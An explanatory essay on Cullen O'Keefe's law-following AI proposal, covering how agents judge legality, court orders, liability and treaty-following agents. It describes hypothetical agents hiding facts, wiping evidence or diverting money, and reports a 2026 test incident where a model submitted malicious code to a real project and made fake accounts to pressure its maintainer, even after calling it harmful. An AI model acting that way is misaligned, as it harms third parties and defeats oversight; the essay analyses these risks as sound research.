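# Cullen O'Keefe's 2022 Sequence on Law-Following AI

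## What law-following AI means, and how an agent would judge whether an act is legal

Law-following AI (LFAI) is a proposal to design AI agents that obey the law even when the people they serve would prefer otherwise. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks for people and do more than answer their questions. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer then working at OpenAI, set out the idea in a personal capacity in four short posts. He published the first two on 27 April 2022 and the last on 2 August 2022. The posts appeared on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two connected websites where researchers discuss the risks of advanced AI, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people interested in how to do the most good.

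In the opening post, O'Keefe credits an earlier discussion about programming an AI not to break the law, which Michael St. Jules started on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2020. O'Keefe has stayed with the subject since. By May 2025, when he discussed it on a podcast with Frazier, DiResta and colleagues (2025, *Cullen O'Keefe on the Impending Wave of AI Agents*), he was research director at the Institute for Law & AI.

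### Intent alignment and the gap it leaves

In law and economics, a principal gives orders and an agent acts on the principal's behalf. O'Keefe writes H for the human principal and A for the AI agent. Much safety research aims at intent alignment, and O'Keefe collects several definitions of it in *Law-Following AI 1*. The shortest, from Paul Christiano, is "A is trying to do what H wants it to do."

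That leaves open what counts as wanting. O'Keefe takes a list from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who distinguishes six things an AI agent could follow:

1. Instructions: what the principal tells it to do.
2. Expressed intentions: what the principal means by the instruction.
3. Revealed preferences: what the principal's behaviour shows a preference for.
4. Informed preferences: what the principal would want if rational and well informed.
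5. Interest or well-being: what is objectively best for the principal.
6. Values: what the agent morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it.

O'Keefe counts everything except values as a type of intent alignment, because each of the other five ties the agent to some fact about H. This category is broad enough to include an agent that pursues its principal's objective well-being, even though that agent may do things the principal never asked for and would refuse if consulted. The boundary with values is also a little unclear, since Gabriel lets an individual define the values, and that individual could be the principal. Neither problem undermines the argument, which requires only that none of the five definitions refers to the law. If H wants something illegal, or would benefit from it, an agent can be perfectly intent-aligned and still break the law.

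O'Keefe claims that leaving this gap open is bad in expectation for the long-term future (bad on average across the ways things might turn out), that it is easier to close than the gap between intent alignment and alignment with moral truth, and that it is therefore worth closing. The first post leaves most of the defence to later ones, but in a reply to a reader O'Keefe sketches why law should be the easier target: it is more or less completely written down, people agree on it more than they agree on ethics, and it has procedures for settling its own ambiguities. These advantages help specify what the agent should aim at, but they may not make it easier to train a system that reliably aims there. O'Keefe, who says he is not a computer scientist, offers no opinion on what training would achieve this.

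LFAI is an addition to intent alignment, and O'Keefe says he is not claiming it can be a replacement. An agent that kept every law while ignoring its principal would be of little use. In Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), supporters still describe LFAI as a complement to intent alignment, and as a competitor to value alignment, which gives an agent moral constraints its principal cannot override.

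### The definition

O'Keefe defines a law-following AI (LFAI) as an AI system "designed to rigorously comply with some defined set of human-originating rules". It interprets those rules using lawyers' techniques and assumes they apply to it as they would to a human.

The set of rules can include contract terms as well as legislation, because two parties can make almost any rule binding between themselves by writing it into a contract. O'Keefe left open which laws the set should include, and readers pressed him on it. He includes the interpretive techniques because law contains many rules about how to read rules, developed to keep decisions fair, predictable and consistent. People who write instructions for AI systems face much the same problem as people who draft contracts, because nobody can foresee every case.

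Existing law puts duties on persons, and AI systems are not persons, so strictly speaking an AI has no law to break. The 2022 definition gets around this by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025), O'Keefe repeats a comparison he had made with his co-author Ketan Ramakrishnan, that telling AIs to follow the law is, for now, a bit like telling cows to follow it.

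O'Keefe follows the definition with an explanation of "intrinsically motivated", but through a drafting slip the definition does not contain that phrase. The explanation still matters because it excludes two agents that might otherwise qualify. One obeys the law because its principal wants it to, and the other because its operators might switch it off if they caught it breaking the law. Unlike an LFAI, both would stop obeying once their reason no longer applied.

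O'Keefe is not entirely consistent about this. Later in the post he suggests that one might create an LFAI by stipulating to an intent-aligned agent that H wants it to obey the law. Such an agent would obey the law because H wants it to, which is the reason he excluded earlier. If the developer fixes the stipulation so that H cannot withdraw it, this difference in motive may never affect the agent's behaviour. If H can talk the agent out of it, the agent is an ordinary intent-aligned agent that obeys the law by default.

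### A mover, a vase and three branches

The first post's main example is a human mover whose principal tells them to move a box efficiently. The mover may not needlessly destroy other people's property on the way, even for the sake of efficiency. An LFAI given the same job would normally not knock over a vase in its path, because that would violate the rights of the vase's owner.

O'Keefe takes the vase example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. In the paper, the designer rewards a machine for moving a box but forgets to mention the vase, and the machine takes the shortest path even if that means breaking it. In O'Keefe's version, property law supplies the missing constraint. An intent-aligned agent already has a reason to spare a vase that belongs to its principal, since she presumably likes it. But if the vase belongs to a neighbour the principal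 does not care about, intent alignment gives no protection, so the protection has to come from the law.

The law's protection has limits of its own, which is why O'Keefe writes "normally" and "unnecessarily". A mover who takes proper care and breaks the vase anyway may have done nothing wrong. So the agent cannot simply store a rule against broken vases. It needs a way of deciding whether this act, with this much care, would be illegal, and O'Keefe offers a rough procedure for an agent considering an act X that would benefit H:

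- If X is clearly illegal, the agent does not do it.
- If X may be illegal, the agent gives a legal adviser all the relevant information in an unbiased way, gets an opinion on the expected legal consequences, weighs them against the benefit to H, and decides.
- Otherwise the agent does X.

Smashing the vase on purpose to save ten seconds falls under the first branch, and moving through an empty hallway falls under the last. Squeezing a wide box past the vase falls under the middle branch, which contains nearly all the difficult cases. O'Keefe wants the agent to weight legal risks heavily and keep them to an acceptable level, though he doesn't quantify either, perhaps alongside compulsory insurance for whoever deploys it. He does not want it to minimize its chance of ever breaking a law, because almost any act carries some legal risk and such an agent would be too timid to use.

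The legal adviser, called the Counselor, could be a human lawyer, though O'Keefe expects that an at least partly automated one would be more robust and efficient in the long run. The agent therefore does not have to know all of the law, but it does have to notice when it is unsure and ask. It might also run the whole consultation internally, without a separate system. When a commenter asked whether that returned the proposal to its starting point, O'Keefe replied that the Counselor was only shorthand for the process of working out how the law might fairly apply.

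The Counselor reports on idealized legality, meaning how a legal dispute about the act would come out, and at what cost, if everyone knew all the relevant facts. O'Keefe excludes whatever does not bear on the substance, including jurisdiction, whether an AI can be a party, and the advantage of having better lawyers. If either side in the imagined dispute uses AI, the other has it too. The Counselor's assessment therefore does not depend on what would happen in a real courtroom or whether anyone would be caught.

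### The same act under two kinds of accounting

An invented example, with figures that are not O'Keefe's, shows how much this matters. A robot mover can save its principal $200 by wheeling a crate across a neighbour's tiled courtyard, but the crate will crack tiles that cost $1,000 to replace. An old agreement between the two households may allow heavy loads to cross. There is a 40 percent chance that a fair, fully informed tribunal would side with the neighbour, in which case it would award the full $1,000. The neighbour is away, and there is only a 10 percent chance that anyone will work out who cracked the tiles.

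The first kind of agent treats legal liability as a possible expense for its principal. It multiplies the chance of discovery by the chance of losing and by the damages, which gives 0.1 × 0.4 × $1,000, or $40. That is less than $200, so the agent crosses. If it can also wipe the neighbour's camera and cut the chance of discovery to 1 percent, the expected expense falls to $4, so an agent trying to minimize liability has good reason to wipe it.

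An LFAI ignores the chance of discovery, so it calculates 0.4 × $1,000, or $400. This exceeds the saving, so it goes around. Wiping the camera would not change that figure, and would be a second act, probably a clearly illegal one. O'Keefe makes the general point in a footnote to *Law-Following AI 4* (2022) that evasion can reduce a principal's expected liability but not the probability that the agent actually broke the law.

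The example also shows, less comfortably, that a large enough gain can outweigh the legal costs. If the saving rises to $500, an LFAI that counts legal costs at face value crosses the courtyard, despite a 40 percent chance that it is doing wrong. If it counts them threefold, they come to $1,200 and it stays out, but it would still cross for a principal who stood to gain $1,500. Its behavior therefore depends greatly on how much weight "heavily" implies.

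### Where the estimates would come from

The 40 percent came from nowhere. A real agent would have to produce it, and O'Keefe lists several reasons why that is hard.

Some legal standards have no settled content until a court applies them. If a mover breaks a vase, for example, a judge or jury decides afterward, on the facts of that case, whether the mover took reasonable care. Waiting for a ruling before every doubtful act would be far too expensive, so O'Keefe would have the agent consult its Counselor and act on its best estimate of how a court would rule. People do much the same, usually without legal advice.

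O'Keefe returned to the point with three co-authors in a much longer law review article, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025). They worry that an agent relying on its own reading of the law might reach wildly unorthodox conclusions and act on them. Having it instead predict what a court would decide ties it to an accepted authority. The prediction must ignore any chance of bribing the judge, hiding evidence, committing perjury or securing a presidential pardon, since none of these makes the act legal. Similarly, US federal judges predicting how a state's highest court would rule may not reason that the swing justice takes bribes. The method fails, however, where no court is ever likely to hear the question, as with many of the rules that bind the executive branch. The idealized dispute in the 2022 sequence works somewhat better there because it doesn't need a real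 court, but the agent would have few past decisions to extrapolate from.

Many laws also depend on the actor's mental state. Breaking a vase on purpose, through carelessness or by pure accident can have three different legal results, and it is far from obvious what "on purpose" means for a machine. In 2022 O'Keefe treated this as a reason to work on LFAI, because anyone who relies on autonomous systems will want to know how a system's objectives and its model of the world, the rough counterparts of motive and knowledge, relate to what it does. He did not offer a method for working out that relationship.

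By 2025 he and his co-authors had several, without committing to any. They note that an intention is plausibly a disposition to act in ways that further some end, which a machine could have whether or not it feels anything. Courts, moreover, have never been able to look inside human heads, and infer mental states from outward evidence. For an AI agent the evidence might include:

- the information it had: a rule could say that an agent "knows" whatever someone fed into it during the task;
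- its instructions, and the methods its developer used to shape its behaviour;
- its written reasoning, since many models now work through a problem in text before they act, and a line predicting a harm is good evidence that the agent foresaw it;
- interpretability research, which tries to connect the mathematics inside a model with concepts that people understand.

O'Keefe and colleagues suspect that courts would do best to consider all the evidence of an AI's intent together, as the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed for corporations, whose intentions are just as hard to identify. That seems right, if only because each kind of evidence has an obvious weakness. Instructions reveal little in the vase case, where the principal only asked the agent to move a box. Written reasoning helps only if it reflects what drove the act, and an agent that knows a court will read its reasoning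 has a motive to write it with the court in mind.

Their last suggestion is to drop the mental-state requirement for some purposes. A deceptive business practice ordinarily requires a false statement and a guilty mind. Lawmakers could define a parallel offence for AI agents that replaces the guilty mind with a different test: whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm. This is probably the most workable of the proposals, since for most public purposes the false statement matters more than the guilty mind. However, it would still leave uncertainty about what counts as "reasonable", which courts settle only afterwards.

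The remaining difficulty, and the one most likely to defeat the procedure, is that an agent hoping for a favourable opinion may keep facts from its Counselor, including what it knows and intends. O'Keefe concedes this, again in a footnote. If the robot in the courtyard leaves out that the tiles will crack, the expected legal cost drops from $400 to nothing. Idealized legality assumes that everyone knows all the relevant facts, but the Counselor can't take into account facts that only the agent has. Researchers call the problem of getting an AI system to report what it actually knows "eliciting latent knowledge", and O'Keefe counts it among the open problems on which LFAI depends. He adds the related problem of how to train an agent to notice legal uncertainty without rewarding it for staying ignorant of the law. An agent that never learns about the old agreement between the households has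 no doubt about the law to resolve, so it goes straight to the last branch of the procedure.

### Weighing illegal acts or ruling them out

One commenter on the first post had a more basic objection to the procedure. A chess program never considers illegal moves, rather than giving them a low score, and the commenter argued that an LFAI should treat illegal acts the same way. In the commenter's view, an agent that trades off legality against usefulness is an optimizer with a penalty attached, and clever optimizers find ways around penalties. The commenter proposed, for example, ruling out any act with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, whatever its benefits.

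The commenter partly misreads O'Keefe, whose first branch excludes clearly illegal acts without weighing anything. But O'Keefe invited the misreading by describing legal risk elsewhere in the post as a heavily weighted term in the agent's objective, since a larger term can always outweigh it. The $1,500 crossing of the courtyard is the kind of trade the commenter had in mind.

The chess analogy fails for the middle branch, because the rules and the position on the board settle whether a move is legal, and no such test exists for an act like crossing the courtyard. The commenter implicitly accepts this by proposing a rule that excludes acts by their probability of doing harm. The remaining dispute is whether a large enough benefit should be able to move the line. A fixed line would keep the robot out of the courtyard however large the benefit, even if the crate held a generator for a hospital.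 That is less harsh than it sounds, because the law often excuses damage done to avert something worse, and in such a case the 40 percent figure would fall.

Fixed lines have a weakness that weighing does not, because they apply to each act separately. A million independent acts, each with just under a one-in-a-million risk of death, carry about a 63 percent chance of killing at least one person, and the rule permits every one of them. A fixed line also doesn't remove the temptation to distort the facts. An agent that wants to act has as much reason to report a probability just below the limit as to report a low expected cost.

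In 2025 O'Keefe still disagreed with the commenter. He and his co-authors want an LFAI to be able to take some legal risks, and they think it should probably be allowed to do some things it predicts may be unlawful, "at least with respect to some laws". That qualification leaves room for part of the objection. Nothing in the three-branch procedure prevents a developer from setting a fixed rule against killing while letting the agent weigh the risk of cracked tiles.

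## A court order and a claim for damages: why loyalty and liability may not keep an agent lawful

Building an agent that judges legality for itself is worthwhile only if simpler methods fail, and existing law already offers a simpler method. A court can order an agent's owner to make it stop, and anyone the agent harms can sue the owner for damages. A loyal agent should then stop when its owner tells it to, and avoid acts that would cost its owner money.

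O'Keefe's second post discusses a court order to stop, and his fourth discusses a claim for damages. In both, he concludes that pressure on the principal will not reliably influence the agent. Part of his reason is that a capable agent could often hide what it had done, or for whom, which he thinks needs little argument. The court-order case is more interesting because he assumes there that the court has found out.

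### An order to stop

Suppose the robot mover now crosses the neighbour's courtyard every day. The neighbour sues, and a court orders the principal to tell the robot to stop. The principal profits from the crossings and would like them to continue, but says "stop" as the court requires. What the robot does next depends on which of Gabriel's five kinds of intent alignment it has:

- **Instructions:** it stops, because its principal told it to.
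- **Expressed intentions:** it carries on, because the principal said the word without meaning it. O'Keefe checks this against a legal dictionary, which ties intending to a desired objective. The principal's objective in speaking was to satisfy the court, and keeping the robot out of the courtyard was no part of it.
- **Revealed preferences:** it carries on, because the principal is visibly pleased when it does.
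- **Informed preferences:** it carries on, because a rational and well-informed principal would probably still want the crossings.
- **Interest or well-being:** it carries on for as long as that is objectively better for the principal.

Only the robot that follows instructions literally stops, and O'Keefe doubts that such a robot would be safe. He quotes Gabriel on King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for, and on an agent that learned to maximize its score in a boat-racing game by going in circles without finishing the race. Developers therefore have good reason to build agents that act on what the principal wants rather than on the literal words, and such an agent can also recognize when its principal has been coerced into giving an order. This is often useful, since an agent that ignores a command given at gunpoint is serving its principal. But a judge's order also makes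 the principal give a command they do not mean, and an agent can treat the two cases differently only if it has some understanding of what makes compulsion lawful, and some regard for it.

O'Keefe supports his reading of intent alignment with an informal survey of alignment researchers at OpenAI. Everyone he asked agreed that an intent-aligned agent would not follow an order its principal did not actually want followed. He doesn't say how many people he asked or how he worded the question, so the survey shows little except that some specialists used the term as he did. Christiano's definition supports him better, since it refers to what H wants rather than what H says.

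### Contempt of court and the principal who cannot comply

If the robot is still crossing the courtyard next week, the judge can hold the principal in contempt and fine or jail them for disobeying the court. A principal who faces jail sincerely wants the robot to stop, and a loyal robot will then stop.

O'Keefe anticipates this and replies that the principal may have a defence. He quotes the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Bryan* (1950), under which a person charged with contempt for disobeying a court order ordinarily "makes a complete defense by proving that he is unable to comply". The principal can tell the robot to stop but may be unable to make it obey. If the defence succeeds, the principal no longer faces jail and so loses the reason for wanting the robot to stop. The robot can foresee this and carry on.

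The rest of the *Bryan* decision is less helpful to such a principal. Helen Bryan kept the records of an anti-fascist refugee organization and refused to give them to a congressional committee. At her trial two years later, she argued that she could not have complied because too few committee members had been present to receive the papers. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that a plea of inability must fail without "even a modicum of good faith" in responding to the summons. Directly after the sentence O'Keefe quotes, the decision also makes an exception for a witness who is responsible for the documents being unavailable. A principal who chose a robot that ignores coerced orders, and who privately hopes it will ignore this one, would struggle to show either good faith or a lack of responsibility for the robot's refusal.

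The defence would also be awkward to prove. According to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual*, inability must be in good faith to defeat a charge of criminal contempt, and the defendant must demonstrate it, at least after some initial showing. Our principal would have to explain that the robot disobeys because it does what the principal really wants. That comes close to admitting that the principal could end the disobedience by wanting it to end, so a court would probably treat it as a refusal rather than an inability.

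O'Keefe's argument is stronger when the purpose of jail is to force compliance rather than to punish. In *Maggio v. Zeitz* (1948), a case about a bankrupt who had not handed over assets to his trustee, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge should not jail someone for civil contempt if that person is presently unable to comply. Jail can't force people to do what they are unable to do. The argument is also stronger for a principal who never set out to defeat a court order and has watched the agent carry out every instruction faithfully until now.

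Some asset protection trusts already work somewhat like the disobedient robot. A person hands property to a trustee, often abroad, to keep it from creditors, and a distress clause tells the trustee to ignore any instruction the person gives under compulsion. When a court orders the person to bring the money back, they ask the trustee for it, the trustee refuses, and they tell the court they cannot comply. O'Keefe reports that these clauses can defeat a contempt charge, though the burden of proof is high and courts have been making the defence harder to use.

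O'Keefe considers two ways the law might respond to AI agents. The first is for courts to commit in advance to rejecting the impossibility defence whenever a defendant's own AI agent refuses to obey. If principals believed them, they would want their agents to comply. But he thinks this might conflict with precedent and would be unfair to a principal surprised by the refusal. He also expects courts to wait until they have seen several such refusals, which would be too late if the first powerful agents have an outsized effect on society. And an agent that understood the new rule might look for ways around the contempt process. The second is to weaken the defence now for people who cause their own inability to comply, a change he finds sensible even apart from AI. *Bryan*'s exception for witnesses responsible for the missing documents suggests that American law already does this in part.

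This problem arises only if the principal wants to disobey the court. Most people under a court order want to comply, if only to avoid more trouble, and an intent-aligned agent will then comply too. O'Keefe's example shows that a loyal agent could break the law, but not how often this would happen.

One commenter found the courtroom scene unrealistic because a superintelligent AI could make every court and police officer vanish, and so would have no need to outwit the judge. The commenter argued that human law affects the world only as far as people can enforce it, and compared relying on it to King Canute commanding the sea. This is a fair criticism of the contempt analysis, since O'Keefe assumes an agent that still has to take courts into account. But it does little to undermine LFAI, because if nobody can enforce the law against an agent from outside, only the law its developers managed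 to build in will restrain it.

### Who answers for the harm

Cullen O'Keefe's fourth post considers an agent that has harmed someone while trying to benefit its principal, whom he now calls P. The victim wants compensation. If the agent were a human employee, the law would discourage such harm by making the employee liable and often the employer too, which is called vicarious liability. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so the law has to hold P liable instead, or someone else such as the developer. A loyal agent should then avoid causing harm to spare P the expense.

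O'Keefe gives four reasons not to rely on this. One is that liability can be evaded, which is why the robot in the courtyard had a reason to wipe the neighbour's camera.

Legal scholars also disagree about whether vicarious liability covers AI agents at all, and the obvious substitute, product liability law, has its own difficulties. The disagreement persisted a year later. In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) points out that an algorithm is neither a person who can be liable nor a natural event like a typhoon, where the victim bears the loss and nobody is punished. He sets out criteria for any scheme of vicarious liability for algorithms and finds that most available schemes fail to meet them, though he is optimistic about finding a better one.

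O'Keefe also objects that vicarious liability alone would leave an AI agent under fewer constraints than a human in the same job. A careless delivery driver may be personally liable to the victim, whatever happens to the employer, while an AI driver would have to consider only its employer's losses.

The argument he finds most decisive grants that lawmakers could solve these doctrinal problems. It goes like this:

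1. Suppose the law does settle when P is liable for what the agent does, perhaps taking into account something like the agent's mental state.
2. A loyal agent should then count P's expected liability as a cost of any act it considers.
3. To estimate that cost, it has to judge whether the act would be a legal wrong.
4. An agent that can make this judgement already has much of what an LFAI needs.
5. It is therefore better to have the agent act on the judgement directly. That saves it from estimating what the act would cost P, and it no longer gains anything by hiding the act.

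The third step holds for vicarious liability in its usual form, where the employer is liable because the employee did something wrong. It fails under strict liability, where the defendant pays for harm whether or not anyone was at fault. The agent then only has to predict the harm, which it could do very well without knowing any law. So the argument depends on which theory of liability lawmakers choose.

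The last step also compares the two arrangements only as ways of controlling the agent. Liability has other functions, such as compensating victims and giving people a reason to be careful about which agents they deploy. O'Keefe accepts some of this, and thinks research on vicarious liability may still be valuable if AI agents come to do most of the world's important work.

Even an agent that judges correctly may not act on its judgement. Recent evidence comes from *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization. It describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. The model submitted malicious code and made fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's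 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of the test, which allowed internet access and left out the company's usual cyber safeguards.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the situation in simulation. They edited the model's summary of its own earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four edits, the model said more often than not, when asked separately, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. After 16 edits, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked despite saying that this would harm real people. For three of those six, the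 gap between what they said and what they did was no longer clear when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

So a developer can't assume that an agent which gives the right answer about an act will refrain from it. This is as much a problem for liability as for LFAI, since both need the agent to act on what it has worked out. The incident does not test O'Keefe's case, because no principal wanted the attack, the researchers asked about harm and scope rather than law, and the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated.

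### Rohin Shah's case for enforcement

O'Keefe had already argued about much of this in a 2020 discussion started by Michael St. Jules, mainly with Rohin Shah, a machine-learning researcher. Shah agreed that organizations' AI systems should be subject to law, and that guaranteeing lawful behaviour would be better than enforcement if it had no downsides. But he doubted that anyone knew how to guarantee it, and thought enforcement would bring most of the benefit anyway.

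Shah assumed that researchers had solved alignment, so an AI system does what its user wants. The police would then have aligned AI too. Their systems could examine what other agents did, infer their motives and detect bad behaviour better than human officers can. Society could also give AI agents fewer rights than people and design them to be easier to inspect. If the owner is liable for whatever the agent does, an agent that cares about its owner has a reason to obey the law.

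O'Keefe replied that an owner in this position would do best to supervise the agent as little as possible and tacitly let it break the law. The agent would find illegal ways to help and could hide them better than a person could, so the owner would run little risk. Human employees are less convenient for such an owner because they can get into trouble themselves, which gives them reason to refuse or to report the lawbreaking.

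O'Keefe also argued that a police AI would need to work out whether an agent had broken the law from its actions and whatever counts as its state of mind. If someone can build that ability into the police AI, he wrote, they might as well build it into the agent. Doing so would avoid an arms race between agents and police and give a clearer view of what the agent was thinking. This is an early version of the argument he called most decisive two years later.

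Shah accepted that building the law into agents would be better if one could do it for all of them, but he pointed out that principals can choose their agents. In a country where the police enforce a speed limit ten miles an hour above the official one, a chauffeur who refuses to exceed the official limit will lose the job to one who will exceed it. This is probably the best objection in the exchange. It means LFAI cannot work as a feature that only some developers offer, because the customers who most need it would buy other agents.

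Supporters now also propose legally requiring agents in certain settings to be law-following, which would answer the objection if the requirements worked. Officials would still have to enforce the requirements, but under LFAI they would check which agents people deploy rather than having to catch each illegal act. Those checks should be easier with a few large developers than when anyone can modify a model at home.

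St. Jules asked about owners whose weapons put them beyond the reach of any court. Shah said that if enforcement really were impossible and the owners were at odds with the rest of humanity, he would prefer building the law into the AI. He gave that a 5 percent chance of working, compared with roughly zero for relying on incentives. He added that he had made up the numbers and would bet against both assumptions.

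### Insurance and government immunity

More than forty scholars discussed liability again at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. Lawfare published the proceedings in May 2026, summarizing the themes of the discussion without reporting a consensus. Some participants thought the rules making employers liable for their employees' actions, or the related rules for corporations, could be adapted to give private companies adequate incentives. Others doubted this, mostly because of insurance.

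Companies that build or deploy AI usually have insurance against claims by third parties, so the insurer pays much of the damages. Liability then makes agents safer only if insurers help their customers reduce the risk or can price it accurately, so that careless companies pay higher premiums. Sceptics at the workshop pointed to cybersecurity, arguably a similar field, where insurance does not seem to have led companies to improve their security much. Insurers have begun to sell policies specific to AI, but nobody yet knows whether they will gather good enough data to do better.

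An agent may also use criminal means to carry out a principal's harmless instruction. Holding the principal fully responsible for the crime seems unjust, but if the principal is not responsible, possibly nobody is.

Participants disagreed much less about governments, and few disputed that liability will deter a government's AI agents less than it deters its human officials. Liability is already a weak check on officials, because immunity rules block many lawsuits against them and governments often pay their damages from public funds. A pardon can also remove the threat of prison. Still, human officials have reputations and consciences, and most want to avoid years of litigation or congressional hearings. An agent that aims only to do what its principal wants has none of these reasons to avoid breaking the law.

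According to Lawfare's proceedings, the case for LFAI is therefore stronger in government than in business, where liability may still be adequate and requirements on developers could favour the large firms that already dominate. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan had argued in a 2025 Lawfare article that AI agents should not do high-stakes government work unless developers have trained them to refuse to violate a core set of laws, including constitutional and criminal law.

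Because liability is weak against officials, legal systems rely heavily on measures that prevent unlawful acts, such as oaths, supervision and injunctions (the kind of court order the robot's owner received). When a court issues an injunction against an official today, the staff who would carry out the unlawful policy also know about it, and some will refuse to go on. Agents that follow the official's real wishes would not refuse. The official could pass on the court's order without meaning it, as the robot's owner did, and would have less reason than the owner to fear the consequences.

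## A deal between two AI developers: whether promises about the future could be kept

In *Law-Following AI 3* (2022), O'Keefe describes how AI agents that ignore the law, like the robot that ignores a court order, affect more people than the neighbour, because they make it harder for anyone to promise today what they will do after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

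Some promises about the future would be valuable. Two leading countries could agree not to race to AGI at the expense of safety, and to share the wealth it brings. A country could give up developing military AI in return for security assurances from countries that do develop it. O'Keefe also mentions agreements on settling space, on the welfare of digital minds and on democratic control of AGI. Such deals often require one side to give something up now and trust the other to deliver later, when the other side may be far more powerful.

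States and companies act only through agents, so their promises are no more reliable than their agents' willingness to carry them out. If those agents are AI systems that will break the law for their principal, the other party has little assurance that even a sincere promise will be kept.

### Why X turns down a deal that would benefit it

In O'Keefe's toy case, two leading AGI developers, X and Y, consider splitting the profits from AGI if both adopt a minimum set of safety measures. X worries that Y will build an agent whose goal is to maximize the value of Y's shares. That agent could create a second agent that secretly earns money and mails cheques directly to Y's shareholders. The money might never pass through Y, so X would struggle to reach it even after finding out. Y's agent might also corrupt the legal process so that X could not enforce a valid claim at a reasonable cost.

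This fear can stop the deal. Suppose, again using invented figures that are not O'Keefe's, that AGI will earn $100 billion for whoever builds it first. If X and Y race, there is a 40 percent chance of an accident that leaves both with nothing, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. If both adopt the safety measures, the chance of an accident falls to 10 percent, but if there is no accident, Y, which is slightly ahead, is certain to finish first and owes X half the profits.

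| | X expects | Y and its shareholders expect |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Deal, and Y pays | $45 billion | $45 billion |
| Deal, but Y's agent diverts the money | nothing | $90 billion |

An honoured deal is worth $15 billion more to each side than a race. But X will sign only if it puts the chance of diversion below one in three, because above that its expected share falls under the $30 billion it could get by racing. At 50 percent, X expects only $22.5 billion. If X refuses, Y loses its $15 billion gain too. This can happen even if Y always meant to pay, because Y can't show that its agent will.

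The firms need more trust to make the deal when the race looks less dangerous. If racing carried only a 20 percent risk of an accident, each firm would expect $40 billion from it, and X would need the chance of diversion to be below one in nine for the deal to be the better choice.

### Six terms

O'Keefe's solution is for X and Y to agree to six terms, each of which answers a particular fear:

1. **All advanced agents are LFAI.** This covers every sufficiently advanced agent that either firm trains, uses, benefits from or deploys. It addresses the secret payments, and "benefits from" should catch the agent posting the cheques even if Y denies owning it.
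2. **Neutral inspection.** Each firm may have a third party inspect the other's agents and their development, in case the other is lying about them. The inspector must keep what it learns confidential, so that neither firm can use inspections for industrial espionage.
3. **Agents told they are bound.** A contract binds the firms that sign it and may not bind their agents. Without this instruction, an agent might obey the law scrupulously and still ignore the deal.
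4. **Full effect.** The firms will generally cause all their agents to give full effect to the agreement. This makes it harder for Y to hand the diversion to an agent too simple to count as advanced, or to an employee.
5. **Equal access to AI in disputes.** Neither firm may use AI to its advantage in a proceeding against the other unless both have free and equal access to it. O'Keefe's worry is that one firm will develop AI "super-lawyers" and keep them to itself.
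6. **Ambiguity resolved toward more constraint.** This addresses loopholes, such as an argument that money which never entered Y's accounts is not part of Y's profits.

O'Keefe says the resulting agreement would "probably not be watertight", but in the example it doesn't have to be. If the terms cut the chance of diversion from 50 to 20 percent, X's expected share rises to $36 billion, which is enough for X to sign.

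The rule on ambiguity may matter more than its place at the end of the list suggests. When an act's legality is unclear, an LFAI weighs the legal risk against the benefit, which here could be $50 billion. Reading ambiguous clauses as prohibitions makes more of these acts clearly illegal, so the LFAI refuses them outright.

Equal access would be harder for Y to accept. Once Y has AGI, its best lawyer may be the AGI, so Y would have to lend X its most valuable product whenever they went to court. The term also covers only legal proceedings, so Y could still use its better AI beforehand to arrange its business in ways that legally reduce what it owes.

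O'Keefe sets competition law aside for illustration, but real firms couldn't. If the law forbids two leading rivals from pooling their profits, a law-following agent would have to refuse to carry out the deal.

### From contracts to treaties

X and Y can at least go to a court that existed before their deal, but two states may have no court whose rulings both accept. In a footnote, O'Keefe gives Ukraine as an example of a failed promise. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had left on its territory in return for security assurances that Russia later violated. Like X, it gave up its alternative first and then depended on a stronger party to keep its word. Law-following agents would have helped only if Russia's forces had relied heavily on them and the agents had put the assurances above orders from Moscow. A government that wants to be able to break its word will avoid building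 such agents, so its partner would have to insist on them before disarming.

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) develops this idea for states. A treaty-following agent carries out its state's instructions but refuses any act that would violate a designated treaty. It has to comply with one text that the parties have negotiated, which is much narrower than the whole of the law.

Maas and Olasunkanmi's case for such agents applies even to states that intend to comply. A loyal agent might break a treaty without orders because it judges that this would help its government. Other states would find it hard to tell this from a deliberate violation and might assume it was one. An honest government is then in Y's position, unable to prove that its agents will comply. They also cite experiments in which AI agents agreed to requests to cheat much more often than people did.

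They sketch one way to build the agent with current technology. Before accepting a goal or taking a step, the agent reasons in writing about which provisions the act might breach, what they could plausibly mean and, where the text is unclear, what other sources or a treaty tribunal have said. It then estimates the likelihood of a breach and refuses if this exceeds an acceptable level. The treaty could set that level, which O'Keefe's 2022 procedure left open.

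The parties need predictable refusals more than humanlike reasoning. It may therefore not matter much to them even if *Mind The Gap* (2026) is right that a language model doesn't weigh legal risk as a human judge does, because it only makes statistical predictions of text. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the parties could test the agents until both sides accept the agents' interpretations. They think the unreliability of a model's written reasoning is a more serious problem, and add that training which rewards a model for pleasing people can lead it to strained interpretations that favour its own government.

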